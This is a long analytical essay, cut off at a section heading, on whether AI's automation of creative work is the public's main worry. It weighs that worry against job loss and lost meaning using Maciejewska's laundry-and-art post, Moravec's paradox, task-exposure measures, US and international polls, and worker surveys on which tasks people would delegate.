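# AI, Jobs and Human Meaning: Is the Automation of Creative Work the Main Worry?

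## Two worries about AI: lost jobs and lost meaning

Language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then produce text. Similar programs make pictures, music and video. As people have started using these forms of artificial intelligence (AI) in offices, studios and homes, many have come to fear for their jobs and pay. Many also fear that AI will take over writing, art and other activities that give life meaning, and that this would be a loss even if nobody's income fell.

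Joanna Maciejewska, a science-fiction and fantasy author, expressed both worries in a post on X on 29 March 2024. She wrote that the push for AI was going in the wrong direction, because she wanted AI to do her laundry and dishes so that she could do art and writing, not the other way round. The post drew nearly 3 million views in less than a week, according to Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art*, and people still repeat it. In November 2026 the German data journalist Jan Eggers opened *Kann KI endlich den Haushalt machen?* ("Can AI finally do the housework?") with a version of it.

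Maciejewska's post combines two complaints. The first is that writers and artists lose their living because clients who used to pay them can now get text and pictures from a program. The second is that a machine that takes over art and writing, the work she most wants to do, harms even someone on full pay.

The worry about lost meaning needs an extra premise, because people can keep painting after a program starts to paint. One possible premise is that most people can spend many hours a week on art only if someone pays them for it, which would make the loss of meaning a result of lost income. Another is that a picture may bring its maker less pride, and less admiration from others, once a machine can produce something similar in seconds. This second premise doesn't depend on money, and it would apply even to an amateur who has never sold a drawing.

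The blog Assistant Village Idiot (2024) called Maciejewska's post a bit snobbish for ranking a hobby above the livelihoods of the many people who do humbler work for pay. The objection has some force against anyone who would welcome robot cleaners but oppose robot illustrators, because professional cleaners need their wages too. It is weaker against Maciejewska, who was talking about her own dishes.

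Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter about AI, had some sympathy with the post but replied to it differently. In *Why I Don't Want AI to Do My Chores*, Romero (2025) argued that chores carry a hidden joy because they are the most common way people exercise agency (the power to act for themselves). He also complained that critics of AI judge things by what they are not. That complaint is about the critics' attitude and doesn't answer their objections. His argument about chores matters more because it casts doubt on the assumption that housework is the meaningless part of life and art the meaningful part, though a person can find value in washing up and still mind losing commissions.

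### Why text and pictures came before housework

One user replied to Maciejewska on X that art and writing had turned out to be much easier for AI than washing dishes. On this view, text and images came first because engineers automated what they could, not because anyone chose that order.

People who take this line often appeal to Moravec's paradox, as Wink (2026) did in *2024 tweet screenshot*. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching the perception and movement of a one-year-old child remained difficult or impossible. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because animals evolved these abilities over a very long time, whereas abstract thought is recent and seems hard only because people are bad at it.

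In his January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that nobody has tested the idea. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. When those are left out, the remaining tasks seem to show that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa. Narayanan concluded that the paradox mainly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. He also pointed out that computer vision was a standard example of a "hard" problem until a breakthrough around 2012.

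If Narayanan is right, the order of automation depends partly on choices, and it makes sense to complain about its direction. Recent work on robots gives this some support. The robot maker Figure tested its machines in 30 homes where they had never trained, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished 56% of the trials, against 9% for a model trained the same way but without the company's large dataset of human behaviour. Enormous quantities of text and pictures were already online when companies began to train language and image models, but somebody had to decide to collect recordings of people making beds. Technical ease therefore explains why the chatbot arrived before the housework robot, but it gives much less reason to think that the gap must last. Housework robots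 do still lag behind. Figure's robots failed nearly half their trials, and 1X, a rival company, sells its $20,000 home robot with remote human help for unfamiliar jobs.

Mollick (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the strongest language models come close to human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. But they cannot yet replace a whole employee. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, sets for its own staff.

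Robots are only a partial answer to Maciejewska. On 30 March 2024, a day after her post, she explained that she had not really been asking for a laundry robot. She wished that AI would take over tasks people hate, such as doing taxes, and leave alone "what we love to do and what makes us human". Doing taxes is screen work that needs no physical skill, so Moravec's paradox does not explain why a computer should be able to write a poem before it can fill in a tax form.

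Eggers suggests a better explanation, which is that chatbots are unreliable and can give completely different answers to the same open question. That is a serious fault in bookkeeping, where an entry is right or wrong, but it matters much less in a picture, since many different versions could please the client. Chatbots have become more reliable since 2024. Eggers has handed much of his own bookkeeping to an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, and the office chores that OpenAI lists for its model *GPT-6 Astra* include filling in online forms and updating customer records. So Maciejewska has begun to get the help she asked for, but AI programs still write and draw too.

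English (2026), in *We Need Rosie from the Jetsons, Not Another Chatbot*, put her complaint in economic terms. He argued that washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners did so much good because they took over unpaid work. The hours they freed went partly into leisure and partly into paid jobs, above all for women. He expects AI to act more like the factory machinery that the Luddites fought, producing more writing and graphics from fewer hours of less skilled work. His argument concerns income and the standing of skilled people, which need to be considered separately from the loss of meaning.

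### The worry about jobs and the worry about meaning

The worry about jobs is that AI will leave people with less employment, pay or economic security. The worry about meaning is that AI will take away purpose, dignity or the value of human expression, even if incomes hold up. If the government made up every lost wage in full, the worry about jobs would largely disappear, and any fear that remained would be about meaning.

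The worry about meaning has three parts, which people often treat as one. The first is that AI will replace creators by doing the writing, art, music or design that used to earn people money or admiration. This part overlaps with the worry about jobs, since an illustrator who loses a commission loses both a fee and a chance to make something. A person who tells a pollster that "AI will replace artists" may have either loss in mind.

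The worry about losing the purpose that work provides is not specific to art. A bookkeeper or a bus driver can also get structure, company and a sense of being useful from a job, and can miss them even after a generous redundancy payment.

The decline of abilities means that people think, create or relate to others less well because they lean on AI, which can happen even if their jobs are safe. In a reply to Maciejewska's post, the artist Mark Humes predicted that people "will forget how to do things". She agreed and gave the example of map reading, saying that many people would struggle to work out which way they face after travelling east and turning left. But most people who have lost that skill do not seem to miss it, which makes the fear hard to assess.

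Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made similar distinctions in *Inviting hard questions* (2026). It listed job loss and the devaluing of creative work as separate concerns, and grouped thinking for oneself, human connection and meaning in life under human agency. Purpose and ability are still worth distinguishing, since an illustrator without work may feel useless but draw as well as ever, and one who is busy and content may slowly lose the ability to draw without help.

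### Tasks, occupations and exposure

Much of the research on AI and work is about tasks, but readers often take its results to be about jobs. An occupation is a kind of job, such as illustrator, and a task is one of the activities that make it up. Researchers studying jobs in the United States usually get their lists of tasks from O\*NET, a government database.

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Suppose an illustrator's work consists of ten tasks: finding clients, agreeing a price, reading the brief, researching the subject, sketching, drawing the final picture, colouring it, revising it after comments, preparing the files for print and sending the invoice. If AI could sketch, draw, colour and revise, exposure would be 40%, and the illustrator might keep the job but no longer do the illustrating. If AI could instead find clients, research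 subjects, prepare files and send invoices, exposure would also be 40%, but AI would take over chores and leave the drawing to the illustrator, which is what Maciejewska asked for. Because the score is the same in both cases, exposure alone is little help in assessing the worry about meaning.

Nor does exposure amount to a forecast of job losses. Take a studio with four illustrators who each work 40 hours a week, and suppose that the exposed tasks fill half of that time and that AI halves the time they need. Each illustrator's weekly output now takes 30 hours. The studio can turn out the same number of pictures with three people, or it can keep all four and produce a third more. Which of these happens depends on whether clients want a third more pictures at the new price, and no list of tasks contains that information. (Observed exposure, a related measure, starts from records of what people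 actually use AI for, in place of judgements of what it could do.)

Automation means AI does a task in place of a person, and augmentation means it helps a person do the task. When a publisher types a description into an image program and prints the result as a book cover, the program has automated the drawing. When an illustrator asks the same program for twenty rough compositions, picks one and paints it by hand, the program has augmented the illustrator's work. The distinction is clearer for a single picture than for a whole trade, because an illustrator who works faster with AI may fill orders that would otherwise have gone to a colleague.

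Tests of current models show that AI can affect the tasks within one job unevenly. Epoch AI's staff asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic in their house style and gave it many examples. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the model included too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. Yet the same model makes basic charts well enough that Epoch now partly automates that step, leaving the designer the work that calls for judgement. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on tests made up of short, well-defined digital tasks would not mean that AI could do the whole profession.

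Paid freelance projects are closer to real jobs because a client orders a finished product. The Remote Labor Index uses such projects to test AI agents on graphic design, animation, audio and other digital work. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The highest automation rate was 2.5% when the index began and 15.8% eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. For an illustrator, this means that the best agent still couldn't match a professional on most commissions at that point, though the share it could match had grown about sixfold.

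### Four senses of "main worry"

Whether the automation of creative work is the main worry about AI depends on what "main" means. It could mean the worry that most people hold, but the count depends on how people are asked. Given a closed list of answers, some people may tick "loss of purpose" who would never have thought of it themselves. An open-ended question brings out what is already on people's minds, but some will leave out a fear they do have.

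The main worry could also mean the one people feel most strongly. A poll may find that a large majority is mildly concerned about jobs, while a small group, including illustrators, is deeply worried about the future of their craft. Counting how many people hold each worry gives everyone the same weight, however strongly they feel.

In a third sense, the main worry is the one with the best evidence behind it. The worry about jobs has an advantage here, because employment leaves records such as payrolls, job advertisements and tax returns, and nobody keeps similar records of people's sense of purpose. If the evidence for lost meaning turns out to be thin, the harm may be small, or few people may have tried to measure it.

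In the last sense, the main worry is the one that would be gravest if it came true, and deciding which one that is takes argument as well as data. A family that loses its income can lose its home, but governments know how to replace income, even if they often choose not to. Benefit offices don't provide a sense of purpose, and a skill that one generation fails to learn may be slow to come back. But an illustrator who cannot pay the rent will not have much time to draw, so a large loss of jobs would also cause a good deal of lost meaning.

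The evidence may well give a different answer for each sense of "main worry". Job loss could come first in every poll while employment records only modestly support that worry, and the decline of people's abilities could do the most lasting damage, though few people might mention it unprompted.

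## What people say they fear most

When pollsters give Americans a list of possible harms from AI, job loss ranks at or near the top. When pollsters ask them to explain in their own words why AI is risky, more of them write that people will become lazy, dependent and less able to think than mention job loss. Fears about art, writing and purpose lead in neither kind of poll, although many people express them when asked about the subject. Most of these differences come from how pollsters ask the questions.

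### Choosing from a list

The largest survey to use a fixed list of possible harms is the Public Record, whose first results Anthropic (2026) published in June. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025, with a separate sample for each state, and weighted the answers to match the US population. Respondents flagged which of 20 harms concerned them personally and rated their worry about each of those on a five-point scale. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people who rely on AI becoming unable to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%.

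These figures count people as worried if they chose any of the top four points on the scale, the lowest of which meant "somewhat worried". The 64% is therefore the share who were at least somewhat worried about jobs, and it gives little indication of how strong their worry was.

Poll results can change a great deal depending on which answers count as concern. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. One question asked how concerned they were, for society, that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2025), 24% were extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and 31% somewhat concerned. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) combined the first two groups and reported 51%. Including the "somewhat concerned", as Anthropic did,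 would have given 82%. That 82% and Anthropic's 64% for job loss don't show that Americans fear more for their abilities than for their jobs, because Pew's respondents did not have to flag the harm before rating it, and Pew asked about concern for society while Anthropic asked about personal concern.

Anthropic asked respondents to pick their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. It did not ask for their three greatest fears, so its results show which fears people have but not which are greatest.

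The survey provides little information about fears for creative work. In its account of the results, Anthropic names seven of the 20 harms: job loss, cognitive dependency, misinformation, criminal use, surveillance, terrorism and AI "going rogue". None of these concerns art, writing or purpose. Anthropic reports that every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents, and that for all but three harms, a majority were not worried. If one of the other 13 harms was about creative work, it worried between a quarter and half of Americans. If none was, respondents had no way to record that fear.

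People in arts and design were the occupational group most worried about cognitive dependency, followed by educators. Some artists and designers may have chosen that item to express a fear about their craft because no other option came closer. Or they may have been worried about dependency itself, since someone who has spent years learning to draw has good reason to notice when others stop learning.

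Job loss was the most common worry among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state, from 71% in Iowa to 57% in Mississippi. The differences by AI use were larger. Job loss worried 54% of people who use AI at work every day and 70% of those who never use it at work. For cognitive dependency, the figures were 46% and 62%. Anthropic suggests that using AI gives people skills that make them feel safer, or shows them what it can't do. People who fear AI may also be more likely to avoid it.

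Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not. So most people with this fear are not describing their own current situation, and may be thinking of children, colleagues, or themselves some years from now.

Job loss is not the top concern in every poll. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could be used to stir up political chaos, and 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently. "Political chaos" covers many possible fears, while "permanently" limits the harm to workers who never find another job. The harms Anthropic names include nothing as broad as political chaos, and the closest is misinformation. A ranking from a closed list depends on which harms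 the pollster included and how broadly each one is worded.

### Explaining the fear in one's own words

In Pew's June 2025 survey, 57% of respondents rated the risks of AI for society high or very high. Pew also asked half of the sample to write down the main reason for their rating, and 1,515 people in that half had rated the risks high. Pew sorted the replies into categories, and a reply could count in more than one.

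The table lists the main categories from Pew Research Center. The last column multiplies each share by 57% to estimate the corresponding share of all US adults.

| Main reason for rating AI's risks high | Share of those who rated them high | Estimated share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Erodes human abilities and connections (total) | 27% | 15% |
| – makes us too dependent, think less, or lazy | 22% | 13% |
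| – harms education and art or artists | 4% | 2% |
| – makes us less human | 3% | 2% |
| – loss of social connection | 2% | 1% |
| – hurts creativity | 1% | under 1% |
| Makes information less accurate | 18% | 10% |
| Concerns over human control of AI | 17% | 10% |
| People will use AI for bad purposes | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |

About 15% of all adults volunteered a fear that abilities and connections will erode, three times the roughly 5% who volunteered job loss. The gap is much larger than the margin of error, which is about three points for a group of this size. In Anthropic's survey later the same year, 64% were worried about jobs. That difference is too large to be explained by a change in public opinion over five months.

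Part of the explanation is that Pew asked for the *main* reason, so a person with four fears would often write down only one. Pew also asked only people who had already rated the risks high. Somebody who expects many layoffs but rates the overall risk as medium never got the chance to mention them, so 5% is a minimum. People also tend to leave out what seems obvious, and 16% of those asked gave no answer. Because the question was about risk to society, it may also have led some people to think less about their own pay.

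The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. In Pew's published list, the item on whether AI will make people worse at doing things on their own comes immediately before the ratings of risks and benefits. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just been thinking about dependence when Pew asked them what was wrong with AI. No earlier item in the published list prompted them to think about job loss in the same way. This probably inflated the 27%, but it is unlikely to explain the whole lead. The two fears ranked in the same order among the smaller group whom Pew asked why they rated AI's benefits as low, with 32% writing about abilities and connections and 7% about job loss.

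At most 5% of those who rated the risks high, or fewer than 3% of adults, volunteered a fear about creative work. This figure assumes that nobody gave both of the relevant answers and that everyone in the mixed "education and art or artists" category was thinking of artists. Adding everyone who wrote that AI makes us less human would bring the total to at most 8% of the high raters, just short of the figure for job loss.

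The large category of fears is about effort and thought. A woman in her thirties wrote that people tend to take the easiest path and that overcoming difficulties forms their character. A teacher feared that children would hand over their curiosity and problem-solving to AI, as well as their creativity, and never find out what real learning involves. Both were talking about the decline of abilities, not about a profession. Of all the fears related to meaning, this is the one Americans raise unprompted.

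### What Claude users told an AI interviewer

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking a set list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. It first asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or their values. Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories, and one person's answer could fall into several. On average people voiced 2.3 concerns, and about 11% voiced none.

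In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%), loss of human autonomy (21.9%) and cognitive atrophy, the loss of skills and critical thinking through over-reliance (16.3%). Concern about meaning and creativity ranked ninth at 11.7%, level with the complaint that AI is too restricted.

The category "meaning and creativity" covers both the fear that creators will be replaced and the fear of losing purpose, which the previous section treated separately. One Colombian respondent, once known as an excellent writer in Spanish, no longer saw any reason to spend time on writing when others would just use AI. This respondent had lost admiration, and perhaps income as well.

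The ranking depends on how the answers are grouped. Pew used one broad category for the erosion of abilities and connections. The nearest equivalents in Anthropic's scheme are three separate categories: cognitive atrophy, meaning and creativity, and "wellbeing and dependency", which covers loneliness and compulsive use and stood at 11.2%. Merging the three would give a figure between 16.3%, if everyone in the smaller categories was also in the largest, and 39.2%, if nobody was in more than one. The merged category would overtake jobs at any total above 22.3%. Anthropic's "jobs and the economy" category also includes inequality and stagnant wages as well as unemployment, whereas Pew's covered only job loss.

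The question's wording probably steered some people away from jobs. It asked how AI could be *developed* against their values, which invites complaints about the product and the companies and governments behind it. Several of the larger categories are complaints of this kind.

Yet concern about jobs and the economy predicted how people felt about AI overall better than any other concern did. Claude had rated the general sentiment of each transcript on a seven-point scale. Anthropic concludes that this issue is more salient than the others, and its data on mixed feelings suggest a reason. People who hope for something from AI usually also fear the harm that goes with it. Those who value its emotional support, for example, are three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. The link is weakest for money, where the correlation between hoping for economic gain and fearing displacement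 was 0.16, against an average of 0.25 across the five pairs of hopes and fears that Anthropic compared. So a person who complains that Claude makes things up is often otherwise satisfied with it, whereas a person who expects to lose a job to AI has less often found a benefit that offsets the loss.

The way the interviews were coded may also explain the link between people's worries and their attitudes. The same model judged both what worried a person and how positive they were from the same transcript. Someone who spends half of an interview on layoffs will sound gloomy, so the two codes will be correlated almost by construction. Anthropic's inference about salience is plausible, but it needs a measure of attitude that doesn't come from the same interview.

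In a separate count, 18% of interviewees discussed economic displacement, but only 4% had seen it happen to themselves or to people around them. About as many (17%) discussed cognitive atrophy, but twice as many (8%) had seen it. Educators reported seeing it 2.5 to 3 times as often as the average person. Unusually, many freelance creatives already reported both gains and insecurity from AI.

Chatbot users don't represent the general public well. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees are active users who found Claude useful enough to keep using, and that asking about hopes first may have encouraged positive answers. Its Public Record gives an idea of the likely bias, since daily users at work were 16 points less worried about job loss than non-users. The 22.3% therefore probably understates how often the general public would raise jobs in an interview like this one. Unreliability probably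 ranked first partly because many interviewees had experienced it, with 29% describing first-hand encounters.

Anthropic, which sells Claude, used it to ask the questions, sort the answers and pick out quotations, and a small team of the company's own researchers analysed the results. Some people may soften a complaint about AI when an AI is interviewing them. Sorting the answers is a more practical difficulty, because a remark that illustrators will soon be out of work could go under jobs, creativity or both. One German interviewee wanted AI to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher and leave painting and poetry to people, but found that the reverse had happened. This is almost exactly Joanna Maciejewska's complaint. Anthropic quotes it under the heading "AI hasn't delivered", because it came up as an answer about whether AI had yet helped, so a reader who looked only at the list of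 worries would miss it.

### Worries outside the United States

Worry about jobs was most common among interviewees in North America (24.6%) and Oceania (24.3%), and least common in Central Asia (15.9%), followed by Sub-Saharan Africa and North Africa (both 18.2%). Richer regions were also more negative about AI overall. Anthropic suggests that Claude's users in poorer countries may be especially keen early adopters, that people in emerging economies often treat new technology as a way to get ahead, and that job loss may feel remote where AI has not yet entered most workplaces.

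East Asia differed from the general pattern. Interviewees there seldom raised surveillance (7%) but spoke about cognitive atrophy (18%) and the loss of meaning (13%) more than people elsewhere, though the figure for meaning was only slightly above the worldwide 11.7%. Regions also differed by at most nine points in their worry about jobs, which seems small compared with the gap between 64% and 5% that came from asking two different kinds of question within one country.

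International polls confirm that worry about jobs is very common and that people in rich countries are more pessimistic about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on Pew's survey of 37 countries, in which concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries and people were also pessimistic about its effect on economic inequality. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The most common fears were job displacement, the loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described AI "taking control" (GZERO Media, 2026). The United States and Canada were the most negative about what AI would do to society, followed by France,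 the United Kingdom and Germany, while Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several international surveys, also shows the most optimism in Southeast Asia and the least in North America and Europe.

Britain has the most detailed recent figures on work from outside the United States. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed the general public, young people, university students and employers in April 2026. More than half of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, and over a fifth feared that rapid job losses could lead to civil unrest, according to The Independent's *Majority of UK fears AI will cause widespread unemployment and civil unrest* (2026). The economic impact worried 69% of workers and 64% of employers.

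### Jobs in general and one's own job

McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that 71% of US adults now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expect more jobs, the same as before. The question, as printed by Pew Research Center (2026), covered the United States over the next 20 years and offered the answers "more jobs", "fewer jobs", "will not make much difference" and "not sure". The answers show what people expect but not whether they mind. Someone who expects fewer jobs and looks forward to a shorter working life gives the same answer as someone who is frightened.

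In 2023, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and the figure was the same in June 2026, although many more people had come to expect job losses. Among adults aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% to 47%, while the share expecting fewer jobs edged up from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. The job market may well be driving the concern of young people who have yet to establish themselves in it. For people nearer retirement, something else about AI must explain the drop in concern, perhaps familiarity.

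People fear less for their own jobs than for jobs in general. In Gallup's 2026 polling, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 27% of workers feared for their own. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* reports a smaller gap, with people somewhat less concerned about their own jobs than about jobs and society at large.

Most people could be right both to expect job losses and to feel fairly safe themselves. If AI cut employment by a tenth, there would be far fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would still have one. Some people are no doubt too confident, because they know the difficult parts of their own jobs but have only a rough idea of what other people's involve. So far, the Public Record has only a hint that the people who worry most hold the jobs AI is best placed to do. In it, people with postgraduate degrees were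 nearly ten points more worried than those with a high school education or less.

Pollsters who ask about AI job losses across the country get figures two or three times as large as those who ask respondents about their own jobs. Reports that "most people fear losing their jobs to AI" usually rest on the question about the country.

### Other people's creativity and one's own

Polls on creativity show the same gap between how people see AI's effect on others and on themselves. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53% of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. Younger adults were more pessimistic, with 61% of those under 30 expecting people to get worse, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. In a 2026 Elon University poll, however, 45% of AI users said AI had improved their own creativity, and 8% said it had made it worse.

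Pew also asked about people's own experience in 2026. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds*, 21% said chatbots improve their creativity, 11% said they harm it and 17% said they do neither. These are almost certainly shares of all adults, since they add up to 49% and The Next Web (2026) reports from the same research that 51% of US adults do not use chatbots. Among users alone, the shares are about 43%, 22% and 35%. The share reporting improvement is very close to Elon's, but the share reporting harm is nearly three times as high as Elon's. Adults under 30 are just as likely to report harm as help, McClain and Park note.

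The 53% and the 45% may both be right. People who find that chatbots dull their thinking may stop using them, which would leave them out of polls of users. Pew's question is also about the future effects of growing use, while Elon's is about the effects so far. And "creativity" can mean either the things a person manages to make or the ability to make them. Someone who designs a poster with an image program may truthfully feel more creative than before but be no better at drawing, or even worse. A forecast that people will think less creatively concerns the ability, while a user asked about personal experience may well be thinking of the poster.

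A less flattering possibility is that people judge others more harshly than themselves. These polls can't rule this out because they recorded opinions and did not measure how creative the respondents were. For the same reason, the 53% figure is evidence that the fear is widespread, but not that it is well founded.

Pew asked more directly about the value of human expression by having people imagine that they liked a painting and then learned that AI had made it. Of the half of the sample who got this question, 49% said they would like the painting less, 3% said they would like it more and 48% said their view would not change. For a song, 38% said they would like it less and 58% said they would feel the same. Respondents were guessing at their own reactions, but the answers suggest that about half of Americans value a painting less when no person made it. This fits the idea that AI could devalue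 art even if no artist lost income.

People object more strongly, however, to AI-written speeches and news than to AI art. In a Pew survey, 71% said they would think less favourably of a political candidate who had used AI to write a speech, and 56% said they would feel less confident about what they had learned from a news article written by AI. A listener can enjoy a tune without caring whether anyone meant it, but a speech is worth little if the speaker didn't mean it, and an article is useful only as far as readers trust it. People seem to want a human author most when someone is supposed to be answerable for the words.

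### Purpose and dignity

Few people mention purpose unprompted. Pew's list of reasons people gave for rating AI's risks high has no category for it. The closest is that AI makes people less human, which 3% wrote. In Anthropic's interviews, which asked several questions and gave people room to develop their answers, 11.7% raised meaning or creativity, a figure that combines worries about art and purpose.

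Concern about losing purpose is much higher when pollsters ask about it directly. In Elon University's 2026 polling, 65% gave the pessimistic answer on the loss of purpose and dignity. A larger share, 83%, expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

Purpose and dignity are not quite the same, so a question that combines them will draw agreement from people who care about either. A person can lose dignity by having to ask for benefits or by having nothing useful to do, and only the first is mainly about money. The 65% who agreed must include some people who would no longer be afraid if their lost income were replaced, but the number is unknown.

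People are also more likely to agree with a gloomy statement than to come up with one themselves. That is a reason to discount the 65%, though hardly to as low as 3%. Open-ended questions favour fears that are easy to state briefly, such as "it will make us lazy", and most people with a job seldom need to think about what it gives them besides pay. They often realise it when they retire or are made redundant, and very few of the people polled had lost their work to AI.

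## Which work people want to keep for people

Joanna Maciejewska's complaint about laundry and art implies that people would hand their chores to AI and keep creative work for themselves. Several studies that asked people about particular tasks and occupations, rather than general fears, partly support this. Workers in the arts are much less willing than others to give up their tasks. But people in less glamorous jobs also want to keep some of their tasks, and many of the occupations that the public would bar AI from entirely involve care or religion.

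### What workers would hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Each worker rated tasks from their own occupation, taken from O\*NET and limited to those people can do on a computer. Workers first said how much they enjoyed a task and how worried they would be about being replaced. They then said how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do all of it, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

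The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. A rating of 3 meant "moderately", so workers may still be willing to give up a task that averaged less than 3. Only about 6% of tasks averaged 2 or less, and about 7% averaged 4 or more.

The table gives some of the highest and lowest averages that Shao and colleagues found.

| Occupation | Task | Average wish to automate (1–5) |
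|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | Schedule appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Payroll clerks | Adjust pay to correct earlier errors | 4.60 |
| Data entry keyers | Keep logs of completed work | 4.25 |
| Graphic designers | Create designs and sample layouts | 1.78 |
| Accountants and auditors | Prepare and examine financial records | 1.75 |
| Graphic designers | Key in information to create layouts | 1.67 |
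| Editors | Write stories, articles or newsletters | 1.60 |
| Ticket agents and travel clerks | Trace customers' lost baggage | 1.50 |

Half of the 20 tasks that workers least wanted to automate belong to editors, graphic designers, video game designers, and producers and directors. The others include tracing lost suitcases and preparing accounts, which few people would call creative. Graphic designers were as reluctant to automate entering information as they were to automate design, which suggests they were protecting their jobs as well as their craft, or that they disliked AI in general.

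Individual entries in the table are not very reliable. Workers who rated the same task often disagreed. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for factors such as workers' income and attitudes to AI, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. Each task also had, on average, no more than about eight ratings. The figure for the arts is more reliable because it pools many tasks. But only arts workers rated arts tasks, so it may reflect their opinion of AI as much as the nature of their work.

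Both worries about AI seem to have influenced the ratings. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22), though both correlations are weak and similar in size. When asked an open question about how they imagined using AI, 28% of workers voiced some concern. Of those, 45% distrusted AI's accuracy or ability, 23% feared replacement and 16.3% were concerned about the lack of human qualities such as a personal touch or creative control. That last group is under 5% of all the workers, so few people outside the arts seem to raise this objection unprompted.

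In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate how pointless 171 tasks felt, using five statements such as that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing the task. Workers' wish to automate a task was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in its pointlessness score. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording vital signs. Across the sample, planning fundraising events felt worthwhile and processing loan applications did not. Many people outside the arts therefore also have work they want to keep, and the drudgery they would give up is often part of the same job.

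Whether AI is taking over the drudgery is a separate question. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same workers and tasks, and compared the tasks by their exposure to AI, estimated from patents. Workers linked the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and emotional awareness. This supports Maciejewska's complaint about the direction of AI. But the researchers chose mostly computer work, so they could not compare writing with scrubbing floors, and they say only that enjoyable tasks "may be" disproportionately exposed.

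Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, compared creative work with housework directly. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered one scenario from each of nine areas of life and said how much of the activity an AI should do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Household management averaged 2.09 and creative work 1.93, a tiny gap in the direction Maciejewska would expect. People most wanted to delegate travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and least wanted to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51). In creative work, 18.3% wanted no AI at all, compared with 18.7% in personal finance.

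One of the household scenarios was adjusting a home's lighting and temperature, which is not a much-disliked chore, so people might have been more willing to delegate laundry. Most of the sample (62%) also had a positive view of AI. Even so, people who feared that automating an activity would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it automated. The effect was small. Each extra point of this fear, on a five-point scale, went with 0.08 points less automation, while each extra point of trust in the AI went with 0.47 points more. Wheeler and colleagues did not test whether the fear mattered more for creative work than for other activities.

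### Poor performance or principle

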